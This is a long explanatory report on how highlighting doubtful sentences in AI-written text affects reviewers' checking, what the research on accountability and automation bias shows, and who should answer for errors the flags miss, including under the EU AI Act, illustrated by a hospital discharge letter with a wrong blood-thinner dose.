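*The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) tested readers who wanted to learn something from an AI's answer. GPT-5 answered queries about a fictional company's documents, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The researchers inserted false or unsupported statements into many of the answers. Twelve people then had up to five minutes per answer to complete three multiple-choice questions, and could open the source documents at any time.

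Each person used four versions of the display. One had no highlights. Another highlighted doubtful sentences in one colour. A third used different colours for sentences that contradicted the documents and sentences the documents did not support. The fourth also explained why each sentence was doubtful.

| Display | All questions correct | Questions on contradicted claims | Questions on unsupported claims | Questions on sound content | Documents opened per 20 answers |
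|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% | 70.1% | 72.1% | 89.9% | 9.3 |
| One colour | 84.4% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 91.2% | 10.8 |
| Two colours | 87.5% | 85.0% | 81.2% | 92.9% | 12.3 |
| Two colours and explanations | 86.9% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 93.3% | 9.1 |

All three kinds of highlight clearly improved readers' accuracy, mostly on questions about false or unsupported claims, and did not reduce it on questions about the rest of the answer. Readers who saw plain highlights also did not open fewer documents, which they might have done if they had relied on the flags instead of checking for themselves.

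The explanations may have had that effect. With them, readers opened about a quarter fewer documents than with two colours alone, and some said they used the explanations as extracts from the sources. The statistical evidence for this drop is weak, and accuracy hardly changed. Readers ranked the version with explanations as the most useful, so an organisation that chose the tool its reviewers preferred could end up with the one that makes them check the sources least.

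The main experiment shows little about unflagged errors because there were none. GPT-5 was also the flagger and marked all 104 false or unsupported sentences, plus 19 of the 501 sound ones, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 85%. The researchers had inserted these errors deliberately, and GPT-5 would probably do worse on its own genuine mistakes, for the reasons discussed earlier.

After their main experiment, Kamei and colleagues ran a small test with bad flags. The same 12 people read 20 new answers with two-colour highlights, but the researchers had deliberately flipped the labels on 10 of them. Readers got 78.6% of the questions right on those 10 and 90.0% on the other 10. Readers without highlights in the main experiment had scored 78.1%, so the bad flags seem to have removed the benefit of highlighting without making people worse than they were unaided.

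That comparison is rough because the questions differed and everyone did this part last, when they were more practised and more tired. The average also combines omission errors, like the one in statement 23, with commission errors.

The quiz makes neglect less likely, because readers return to any claim they are asked about, highlighted or not. The doctor reading the discharge letter has no such questions. If nothing makes her wonder about the blood thinner, she has no particular reason to look at its dose again.

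### Which of these studies could have detected neglect?

To measure how much reviewers neglect unflagged parts, researchers need real or planted errors in those parts, a record of who found them, and a comparison group that reviewed the same material without flags.

| Study | Who wrote the material? | Were there errors in unflagged parts? | Could the researchers compare how often people found them with and without flags? |
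|---|---|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues | Mostly people | Yes, over half of those planted | Yes, but they report only totals, so the rate has to be estimated |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | AI | Yes, one known case | Yes, with nine to 11 people per group |
| Liu and colleagues | Not stated | Yes, in 46% of changes | No, they did not test reviewers |
| Khojah and colleagues | People, though some carried an AI label | Yes | No, they did not record who found the faults |
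| Sarti and colleagues | AI | Yes, but few of those planted | Yes, for a handful of errors and for all edits |
| Kamei and colleagues | AI | None in the main experiment | No |

The strongest sign that reviewers neglect unflagged problems therefore comes from human-written code, and from an estimate that depends on how hard the unlisted problems were. The tests on AI-written material either had too few unflagged errors or measured edits instead. The small numbers are probably a bigger limitation than the code's origin, since developers would have had to find the hexadecimal bug the same way whoever wrote it.

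The experiment by Tufano and colleagues was almost large enough to reliably detect a drop from 50% to 25% in how often reviewers found problems GPT-4 had not listed. That would take roughly 58 chances to find such a problem in each group, or somewhat more because each developer had several. The experiment had 24 reviews per condition with about four planted problems each, which gives 96 chances, and about 56 of those involved problems GPT-4 had not listed. The researchers have published their data, so it should be possible to compare the same unlisted problems with and without GPT-4's comments and remove most of the doubt about whether those problems were simply harder to find.

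Even a clear result would not show how people check AI output when they may have to explain a missed error, as the doctor may have to do to the medical director or the patient's family. Khojah and colleagues told their participants that nobody would assess their performance, and the developers who stopped at GPT-4's list had no employer or customer waiting for the corrected program.

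## Does holding reviewers accountable make them check more?

Psychological research since the early 1980s has found that people think better when they expect to explain themselves, but only under certain conditions.

### When having to explain yourself helps

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999. According to *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), they found that accountability usually helped most when people learned about it before deciding and did not know their audience's views.

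Suppose a manager asks an analyst whether the firm should buy a competitor. If the analyst knows that the manager wants to buy, it is easiest to recommend buying and collect reasons for it. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, call this shortcut the "acceptability heuristic". An analyst who doesn't know the manager's view has to prepare for objections from either side, and may find flaws in the argument while doing so. Timing also matters, because an analyst who has already recommended the purchase will be tempted to defend it.

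In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added another condition, that people must respect the audience. He also said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement and some make it worse. *The social context of accountability* reports an experiment in which 191 people rated someone's performance. Those who expected to justify their ratings to a supervisor, and knew that the supervisor had a low opinion of the person, gave harsher and less accurate ratings.

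The most promising arrangement would be to tell the doctor, before she opens the letter, that a colleague she respects may ask about any of the 40 statements. If the hospital asks questions only after a patient has come to harm, she has to defend a letter she has already signed. If she knows that the medical director mainly looks at whether she settled every flag, she can satisfy the director without reading statement 23. Wilkins points out that people at work usually know who will judge them, so the condition that worked best in the laboratory may be uncommon outside it.

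### Answering for the method or for the result

Patil and colleagues distinguish process accountability, in which an organisation judges the doctor only on how she checked the letter, from outcome accountability, in which it judges her only on whether the letter was right. Most workplaces mix the two.

In laboratory experiments, process accountability has mostly worked better than outcome accountability. People who expected to explain their method searched for information more thoroughly, gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less likely to keep putting money into a failing project. One proposed reason is that outcome accountability puts people under more pressure to be right without giving them a way to manage that pressure. Another is that people think more flexibly when they know a defensible method will protect them from blame for bad luck.

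Outcome accountability did better in some experiments. It improved performance on tasks that required judging the whole, but reduced it on simple analytical tasks. In another experiment, people held accountable for their accuracy were more likely to abandon a rule the experimenters had given them and look for something better. That could hurt if the rule is good, but a doctor who suspects the flagger misses things ought to look beyond what it flags.

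Patil and colleagues, including Tetlock himself, doubt that the advantage of process accountability carries over to organisations. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which methods their evaluators considered good, so they had to work out one they could defend to anyone. A hospital normally tells its staff which method to use. If the rule is "compare every flagged statement with the record and note the result", the doctor can follow it perfectly and still pass on the wrong dose. The rule would then protect her from criticism without making her think harder about the letter.

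The experimenters also treated people differently. Those who were accountable for their method usually expected an interview, which suggests interest in their reasoning, while some who were accountable for results expected only a bonus if they did well. Part of the apparent benefit of process accountability may therefore come from being taken seriously. Patil and colleagues note that changing a word or two can turn a request for an explanation into a demand for one, and they expect less benefit when people feel that the rules imply they are incompetent.

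Outcome accountability has a practical weakness in targeted review, because many missed errors never come to light. If the family doctor spots the 10 mg dose and corrects it without telling anyone, the hospital doctor never learns of the error and is not held accountable for it.

### Students who answered for different parts of a job

Accountability research mostly concerns people's opinions and decisions, and few experiments have studied accountability in people using an automated aid. Wilkins found two earlier experiments that did.

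In the first, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used the simulated flight described earlier, where an automated aid failed to announce some events and gave wrong instructions on others. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not held accountable for anything. Students held accountable only for how fast they responded, or for how well they kept a symbol on the moving target, showed no such reduction.

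The difference fits the way the task was designed. According to Skitka, the tracking task was continuous and needed the most sustained attention, while the map and gauges needed only an occasional look. A student who expected questions about tracking had reason to watch the target and leave the gauges to the aid. A student who expected questions about speed had reason to follow the aid's instructions at once, since checking them takes time. Only students who were held accountable for accuracy or for everything had reason to verify what the aid told them and look for anything it had left out.

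Accountability reduced omission errors, but training and instructions to verify the aid's messages did not do so in Skitka's experiment for NASA. An instruction to check does not give people a reason to keep checking for an hour, but the prospect of an awkward conversation afterwards may.

However, no students in this experiment were held accountable only for the events that the aid announced, as a doctor might be held accountable only for flagged passages. The students were also watching instruments, not reading AI-written text. A wrong dose in a fluent sentence is harder to notice than a gauge in the red zone, so a doctor who reads the sentence because she is accountable may still miss the error.

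In the other experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* by Shah and Bliss (2017), 52 students searched for targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Wilkins describes it as further evidence that accountability reduces errors and improves performance when people supervise automation.

To find out whether the effect depends on having an authority figure in the room, Wilkins had 40 people play a game alongside an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups shared different amounts of resources with the partner and ended with different scores. But they did not differ significantly in how prepared they said they were to justify their decisions, which was Wilkins's measure of how accountable they felt. Expecting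 an interview can apparently change what people do without changing how accountable they say they feel.

### Pilots who felt accountable

In an experiment with airline pilots, by contrast, making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed to report a problem or reported one that did not exist. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, report the same relationship among both students and commercial pilots.

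Merely assigning accountability may not work, but the correlation is weak evidence that organisations should make reviewers *feel* accountable. Careful pilots may be more likely both to check their instruments and to feel accountable, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might change nothing. Some pilots may have felt accountable because they had checked thoroughly and knew they could explain what they did. The researchers also found the relationship by going back through the data after the planned comparison had failed, and anyone who tests enough relationships will find some by chance.

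The lack of an effect from assigned accountability is not conclusive either. Airline pilots already answer to their employer and regulator, and their own lives are at stake, so a researcher's questions may have added little to the accountability they already felt. Students start with no such duty. If this explains the difference, hospital doctors are probably more like the pilots, because they already answer for their patients. A new rule making them accountable for AI-written letters might then change less than the student experiment suggests.

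When the pilots explained their decisions, they also tended to remember signs of trouble that had not been there but would normally accompany such a problem. This is a problem for process accountability, which relies on people's accounts of how they worked. A doctor who usually compares the dose with the record could sincerely tell the medical director that she had done so this time, when she had not. The director would learn more from a log of which parts of the record the doctor had opened.

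### A bonus for accuracy and a box to fill in

Neither flight experiment involved text or figures from an AI system. The annotation experiment mentioned earlier, from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), came closer. Online workers each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions and checked figures supposedly extracted by AI from company reports. Above each table was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the worker had to accept or reject. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand to control the errors.

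The experiment varied three things at random. Half the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. Half the workers could win a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 fee if they were among the most accurate 10%. The first three figures were all wrong for half the workers and all right for the others. The results cover the remaining seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

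Workers who had to type in a correction let more wrong figures through, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for workers' characteristics and the time they took. An organisation that tracked only accuracy would therefore not notice that more of the AI's errors were getting past its reviewers.

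Organisations often enforce accountability with paperwork. If a doctor must write a justification each time she changes a statement but can approve one with a click, the rule discourages the checking it is meant to encourage. Requiring the same short note for both choices would remove that imbalance, though it would mean more typing.

The bonus made no meaningful difference to any measure. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to improve checking by rewarding results, but the incentive was weak. Workers had a one-in-ten chance of winning the bonus, which made it worth 7.5p to the average worker, or about 4% of the fee. They could only gain from it, and they did not have to explain their mistakes. The result is therefore better evidence about small prizes for good results than about accountability in Bovens's sense.

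Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers were already trying hard and that some errors were too difficult for them. The accuracy results support this. Workers caught 82% of wrong figures when the digits were garbled and about 77% when the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when they had to understand the reporting rules to see the error. Holding reviewers accountable cannot give them knowledge they lack, so for errors of that kind the hospital would do better to choose a different reviewer.

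Early experience of the AI made no clear difference either. Workers who had just seen three wrong figures were no better at judging the next seven than workers who had seen three correct ones. Three examples may have been too few to change the workers' view of the AI, or the workers may have judged each table separately. The link described earlier between workers' attitudes to AI and the errors they caught comes from comparing different people, so it does not show that making a reviewer more sceptical would make them more accurate.

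### Teachers who let a harsh grade stand

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested professionals on a familiar task. They sent 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise in their own subject, with a list showing which of its five answers were correct. The exercise already had a grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The student deserved 8 in one version, with four correct answers, and 2 in the other, with one. Some teachers learned that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI system had. They then entered their own grades.

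| Suggested grade | Fair grade | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair grade, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair grade if they believed it came from an AI. The difference was 0.2 points (14%), or 0.3 points (22%) after adjusting for the teachers' subject, region and other characteristics. When the grade was too lenient, the AI label made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the label moved teachers up to 0.4 points further from the fair grade.

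The label mattered less than the suggested grade. A teacher who kept the suggested 5 would have been 3 points away from a fair grade. Even with a colleague's grade and the answers already marked, the average teacher was still nearly 1.5 points away in the harsh version and almost 2 points away in the lenient one. Some of this gap may have been deliberate. In their comments, several teachers said they consider illness, learning difficulties or a hard family life when grading, which would explain a few extra points for a weak exercise but not a low grade for a good one.

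Goulas and colleagues did not vary whether teachers had to justify their grades, but they asked the teachers afterwards how able and how responsible the original grader seemed. From these answers, they estimate that perceived responsibility accounts for 47% of the AI label's effect on harsh grades, and perceived ability for 73%. The two estimates come from separate calculations and overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. The researchers interpret the results to mean that teachers leave a harsh grade alone when they regard the AI as competent and answerable for it.

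If that explanation is right, a doctor who sees the flagging tool as responsible might check less herself. But the teachers gave these ratings after they had graded, so they may have been partly justifying what they had just done. The ratings also fit the explanation poorly, because it requires teachers to have seen the AI as more able and more responsible than a colleague, and on average they saw it as less so. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". The evidence for the label effect itself is stronger, because the researchers assigned the labels at random.

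The teachers had little reason to make an effort, since no student received the grade and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. The experiment does not show whether they would have corrected more if a parent could ask them to defend the grade.

### What reviewers answer for

The student flight experiment gives the best evidence that people check what they expect to answer for. It suggests that making the doctor accountable only for the flags would lead her to check the five highlighted statements in the discharge letter more thoroughly, but give her no additional reason to read the other 35. If she is short of time, she would probably give those 35 less attention, just as students who answered for tracking had reason to neglect the gauges. Making her accountable for the whole letter should make her more likely to check statement 23, provided that she has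 time and believes someone might ask about an unflagged statement.

This inference goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the students were held accountable for different kinds of performance, such as speed or accuracy, whereas the doctor would be accountable for different parts of one text. A search found no experiment that varies whether reviewers who can see the flags are accountable for the flagged parts or for the whole text. In 2019, Wilkins listed a closely related gap in the research, which is whether accountability can direct people's effort to a chosen part of a task.

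Wilkins sees this as an opportunity. The operator of a complex drone cannot attend to everything, so it might help to hold the operator accountable mainly for one task, such as navigation, and let automation handle the rest. Supporters of targeted review could make the same argument for a doctor who has three minutes to check each letter. The argument is good if the flagger catches nearly everything that matters, but poor for the many current tools that miss most omissions.

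A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle much of this. Three equal groups of doctors would review the same AI-written letters, with the same highlights and time limit, and with errors planted in both flagged and unflagged statements. Beforehand, one group would be told that they would have to explain how they had handled the flags, another that they might have to explain any statement in the letter, and the third would be told nothing about explaining. If doctors accountable only for the flags found fewer of the unflagged errors than doctors told nothing, the narrow duty would be drawing attention away from the rest of the letter. If those two groups found equally many and doctors accountable for the whole letter found more, the narrow duty would do no harm but would miss a chance to get the rest checked. Adding a fourth group, accountable for the whole letter but shown no highlights,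 would show whether accountability can make up for any neglect the highlights cause.

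## Who should answer for an error in a part that was not flagged?

A hospital can decide what its doctors answer for, and that decision probably affects what they check. Whether it is fair to blame the doctor for the wrong dose is a separate question, which depends on the two conditions introduced at the start: she must have had some control over the error, and she must have known about it or been in a position to know.

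The reviewer meets the control requirement because she could have corrected the dose, even though she didn't write it. The knowledge requirement is harder to apply, because if only actual knowledge counted, nobody who failed to look could be blamed. The usual answer is that ignorance excuses her only if nobody could reasonably have expected her to avoid it. Most of the disagreement about unflagged errors is about what is reasonable to expect of a reviewer when the highlights direct her attention elsewhere.

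Two people who could each have stopped an error may both be fully to blame for it. So if the hospital's managers deserve more blame than they first admitted, the doctor does not automatically deserve less.

### Three versions of the wrong dose

Suppose first that the doctor has the whole letter, with five statements highlighted, and as much time as she needs. She could have compared statement 23 with the record, so she had control. She also knows that the dose of this blood thinner changes after the first week. Her best excuse is that the highlights drew her attention away without her noticing, as they may have done to some of the translators described earlier. This excuses her only in part, because she could have made a habit of checking every dose before looking at the flags.

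Now suppose the tool shows her only the five flagged statements. She is not to blame for missing a wrong dose in the part she could not see, but she may still be at fault for signing. If her name appears under the complete letter, the family doctor will assume she read all of it, when she saw only an eighth. That fault is more serious if she could have opened the rest with one click.

In the third version she sees everything but has only 30 seconds, enough to check one of the 40 statements at the half a minute per statement assumed earlier. In principle she had both control and knowledge, since the dose was on her screen and the record was available, but she could have checked the dose only by leaving all five flags unchecked. The more serious charge is that she agreed to sign letters at that pace, and how serious it is depends on whether she could have refused. A senior doctor who never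 complained has a weaker excuse than a first-year doctor whose supervisor sets the schedule.

Other people have something to answer for in each version:

| | Whole letter, enough time | Only the flagged statements | Whole letter, 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever set the flagging threshold | Choosing a miss rate on the assumption that someone reads the rest | Choosing a miss rate when nobody reads the rest | The same as if nobody reads the rest, provided they knew the pace |
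| Employer | Telling doctors what the tool tends to miss | Leaving 35 statements without a reader | Setting a pace that makes the check impossible |
| Developer | Accurate claims about what the flagger catches | Those claims, and any design that hides the rest of the letter | Those claims, and any promise that 30 seconds is enough |

No threshold catches every error, so choosing one that misses some is not in itself a fault. But a hospital that adopts a limit like the 15% that Bedi and colleagues used should have someone who can explain why it chose that figure and why it did not set a stricter one for doses. That person may not realise that they made a decision about patients' safety, particularly if they accepted the vendor's default.

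The developer's responsibility depends largely on which failures it could foresee. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) discusses AI that classifies cells in bone marrow samples. Gitau asks whether a developer should answer for a model that was overconfident where "overconfidence was foreseeable", and considers the division of responsibility between clinician, developer and institution unresolved. Flaggers based on uncertainty scores are known to miss confident errors, so a developer who sells one to hospitals without warning them about this shares responsibility for statement 23.

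Gitau also worries that pathologists will lose the skill to recognise the AI's mistakes as it takes over their routine work. If they do, an employer's responsibility for a missed error may begin years earlier, when it stopped giving staff enough practice.

### Whoever signs owns everything

Many people would hold the doctor answerable in all three versions because she signed the letter. The family doctor relies on that signature and cannot tell which statements anyone checked. Holding one person answerable also prevents everyone involved from blaming someone else. Many people contribute to an AI-written letter, so it can be hard to say who was responsible for any one sentence. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this difficulty "the problem of many hands".

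Defenders of this view can treat ownership as a role that the doctor accepts in advance. The role obliges her to explain what went wrong and help put it right, even when she could not have prevented the error and is not to blame for it.

This view has strong support in software development. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 code reviewers in 31 countries. Most had reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that appeared to be largely AI-written. Before reviewing one in detail, 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code, and 32% looked for an explicit statement of ownership. One respondent wrote, "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output".

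Many projects have similar written rules. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose them and 74% required human involvement. Some projects make contributors responsible for understanding, checking and maintaining whatever they submit. Under such a rule, a contributor cannot excuse a faulty line by saying that no tool flagged it.

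However, these rules make the person who submits the code responsible, and that person is usually not the reviewer. The reviewers Rahman and colleagues asked have an interest in that answer, but the engineers and managers in LeadDev's survey tended to agree.

It makes sense to hold the submitter responsible, because they chose to use AI, decided how much code to send at once and could test it for as long as they liked. A doctor whose hospital uses AI to draft every letter made none of those choices. She is more like the code reviewer in that respect, but only her name is on the letter.

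Aviation has had a rule of this kind for decades. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, quotes the American regulation that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and "the final authority" over it. The rule gives pilots authority along with responsibility, so a pilot who thinks a flight is unsafe can refuse to take off. The doctor would have equivalent authority if she could hold a letter back until she had checked it. She can do that in the first version of the case, but probably not in the third.

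### When the nearest person takes the blame

Elish argues that even in aviation, responsibility no longer matches control, because autopilots now do much of the flying but pilots still carry all the responsibility. She calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, an operator can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system's reputation.

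One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. But two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated planes, and the controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The stall warning also stopped when the plane's angle became extreme and started again whenever the pilots began to correct it. Airbus had already recognised the sensor problem, but nobody had yet replaced the sensors on this plane.

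Her point about certification also applies to targeted review. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard, only the pilots failed on Flight 447. Similarly, a flagger sold as catching 95% of errors can miss statement 23 and still be working as advertised. If the hospital's investigators look only for a malfunction, they will blame the doctor.

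Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses of radiation while showing technicians that it had delivered none. Patients and families sued the manufacturer, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to see the fault, and that investigators had spent months studying the causes before the accidents became public.

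The doctor who saw only five statements is in much the same position as those technicians, so she might escape blame too. In the other two versions, the doctor had the wrong dose on her screen. An outsider who learns only that fact would probably judge those two doctors alike, although only one had a fair chance to catch the error.

Elish draws on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, mainly in America, so her work cannot show how often operators get more blame than they deserve. She does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver may have been streaming a television programme. Uber can be criticised without excusing the driver, because its software failed to recognise the pedestrian and running it disabled the car's built-in automatic braking.

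### Feeling responsible without much control

Reviewers may also blame themselves for errors they had little chance of preventing. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me*, 274 people recruited online watched ten simulated drone flights. Each flight ran into trouble, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose a response. The screen always showed six responses, but an AI system greyed out the ones it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with six to choose from and others with four, two or one. On the last flight, every response led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI system and its developer each were for the crash.

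People with only one available response felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. Having six responses rather than two made no significant difference to how responsible people felt. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, which suggests that appearing to have a choice is enough to make people feel responsible.

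The ratings may partly reflect earlier flights, though. Participants with one response made better decisions on the first nine flights, so they had fewer crashes of their own to feel responsible for. Participants were also judging a simulation in which no one got hurt. And how responsible people feel does not show how much blame they deserve.

Still, the result raises a concern about the third version of the discharge case. The doctor can see the whole letter and edit any line, so she may feel fully responsible even though she had time to check only one statement. The researchers warn that designers could exploit this by offering people choices that make no real difference.

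Participants did not clearly shift the lost responsibility to anyone else. Those with one response held the developer no more responsible than the others did. Their ratings of the AI system's responsibility differed significantly only from those of participants with six responses. The researchers did not ask about the overseer's employer. If reviewers react the same way, an organisation that narrows their choices will make them feel less responsible without making anyone else feel more responsible.

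### Answering only for the assigned part

Some would say that the doctor's duty ends with the five flagged statements if the hospital asked her to check only those. She checked them properly, and it seems unfair to blame her for work nobody gave her. Most complex work depends on limits like these. A surgeon, for example, relies on the laboratory to identify a patient's blood group and does not repeat the test before operating.

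Limiting what each reviewer checks can also put the right person on each part. Rahman and colleagues received 171 usable suggestions for team rules on AI-written code, 15% of which involved sending risky changes to a specialist or another responsible person, much like the fixed rules for code described earlier. It would make little sense to hold such a specialist responsible for a spelling mistake elsewhere in the same change.

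But the surgeon can rely on the blood test because the laboratory answers for it. In the discharge letter, the doctor leaves the 35 unflagged statements to a tool, which cannot answer for them. Limiting the doctor's duty is fair to her, but it leaves no one to answer for those statements unless the hospital names someone.

The hospital can reduce how much she must search for errors, but she must still act on any she happens to see. If she notices the 10 mg dose while checking a highlighted sentence next to it, she has to correct it. Similarly, if she knows that the tool often misses wrong doses, she cannot simply accept an assignment that leaves them out, and should at least tell someone.

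The signature is also a problem because the family doctor does not know how the hospital divided the work. The letter could state which five statements a doctor had checked. That would be honest and might prompt the family doctor to confirm the dose, but it would also pass the checking to someone who never agreed to do it and may not have access to the hospital record.

### Making the institution answer

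A third view holds the hospital mainly responsible, because it chose the tool, approved the threshold and set the pace. Green (2022) argues for a similar view in government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms' decisions and found that people generally cannot do this oversight, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift blame from agency leaders and vendors to frontline staff.

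Lack of time is part of the problem. A source quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green* says overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight will work. The public would then have a say. A hospital that followed the first part of this advice would test whether its doctors, working at their normal pace, find errors that the tool does not flag. Doctors with 30 seconds per letter would almost certainly fail this test, and the hospital could no longer present their signatures as a safeguard.

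The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too sweeping if it means that adding people never helps. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers than radiologists without it. But a policy of human oversight usually promises that a person will catch the AI's mistakes. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed, which suggests that this promise is much harder to keep.

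Employers also control most of the conditions that reviewers need. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) write in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that effective oversight depends on what overseers can know about the system, what they can change, whether they can stay attentive and act on what they see, and what motivates them. They also argue that a person who has to approve every output, and does so by routine, provides no oversight.

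A three-month study followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors could mark what the assistant had done badly, but the lecturer used their feedback to update it only once, and they remained unsure whether their work mattered. Changes to the reviewing software made the work more interesting but did not remove that doubt. A doctor who corrects similar dosing errors every week, and never hears whether anyone has adjusted the tool, has the same problem. She can fix individual letters but cannot control how many wrong ones reach her.

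The main objection to holding the institution responsible is that it may mean holding nobody responsible. A hospital can pay compensation and publish an apology without identifying anyone who made the decisions. One response is to ask who, inside or outside the hospital, understood the system well enough to answer for it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer two conditions that help answer this question. They developed the conditions for autonomous weapons but intended them to apply more widely, for example to self-driving cars. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, what the system does must always be traceable to at least one person who helps design or operate it. That person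 must understand what the system can do and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

The flagger in the discharge case does badly on tracking. The hospital has letters checked mainly to protect patients, but the flagger does not factor in how much harm an error could do. It also did not respond to the most relevant fact in the record, the change from 10 mg to 5 mg.

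Whether the case meets the tracing condition depends on what people at the hospital knew. If the head of clinical safety chose the threshold, knew roughly how many errors it would let through, and accepted responsibility for that choice, the hospital can trace the unflagged error to someone who understood the risk. If the vendor supplied the threshold and nobody at the hospital asked what it meant, the doctor may be the only person left to answer for the error, and she never knew how many errors the tool misses.

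Giving every doctor an hour's training on the tool would not be enough to fix this, even if the hospital then declared that they understood it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's reasons for rejecting mere presence "in the loop" apply here too. A person may be able to influence some parts of a process but not the ones that matter morally, like the doctor who saw only five statements. Circumstances may also make it impossible to respond properly, as they did for the doctor with 30 seconds. Training would not give either doctor any more control over statement 23.

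The tracing condition requires only one suitable person, so it does not determine how to divide blame among several. It also does not excuse the doctor who had the whole letter and enough time. She should answer for missing the dose error, and the head of clinical safety should answer separately for deciding how many such errors would reach her without a flag.

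## How do courts, regulators and jurors judge the reviewer?

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility in a way somewhat similar to that argument. Its oversight duties fall on the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it, but not on a hospital doctor who checks the output as an employee. In a malpractice suit, by contrast, jurors have to decide whether that doctor was careful enough.

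### Human oversight under the AI Act

The Act's main oversight rules cover only high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as deciding who gets welfare benefits. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that is regulated under the laws listed in Annex I.

A tool that drafts discharge letters may not be high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. AI in a product can be high-risk if it serves as a "safety component", but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes from that term systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance, efficiency or convenience. The tool could still be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that an outside body has to assess.

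The law firm Arthur Cox concludes from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that a high-risk tool remains high-risk even if a doctor signs off on its output. The classification depends on the system's purpose, which human involvement does not change.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, which the article describes as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output.

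Article 14 requires people to oversee the system, with measures proportionate to its risks, autonomy and context of use, but it does not require a person to read every output. A hospital could cite that wording to defend targeted review, and a provider could present the highlights as one of the interface tools that the article calls for. The article prescribes a specific check only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

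Highlighting can therefore probably satisfy Article 14 if the doctor sees the whole letter, can change any of it and knows what the flagger tends to miss. An interface that shows her only the five flagged statements is much harder to defend, because she cannot override the others. Triage is less clear. Someone who regularly checks a sample of the unflagged letters arguably oversees the system without reading every letter. If nobody reads any unflagged letters, the hospital is unlikely to notice the "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" that overseers are supposed to detect.

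Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, but a provider does not have to show that they resist it. A provider might therefore meet the requirement with training and an on-screen warning, neither of which significantly reduced omission errors in Skitka's second flight experiment. Even with both, the doctor could be just as likely to miss the dose in statement 23 as without them.

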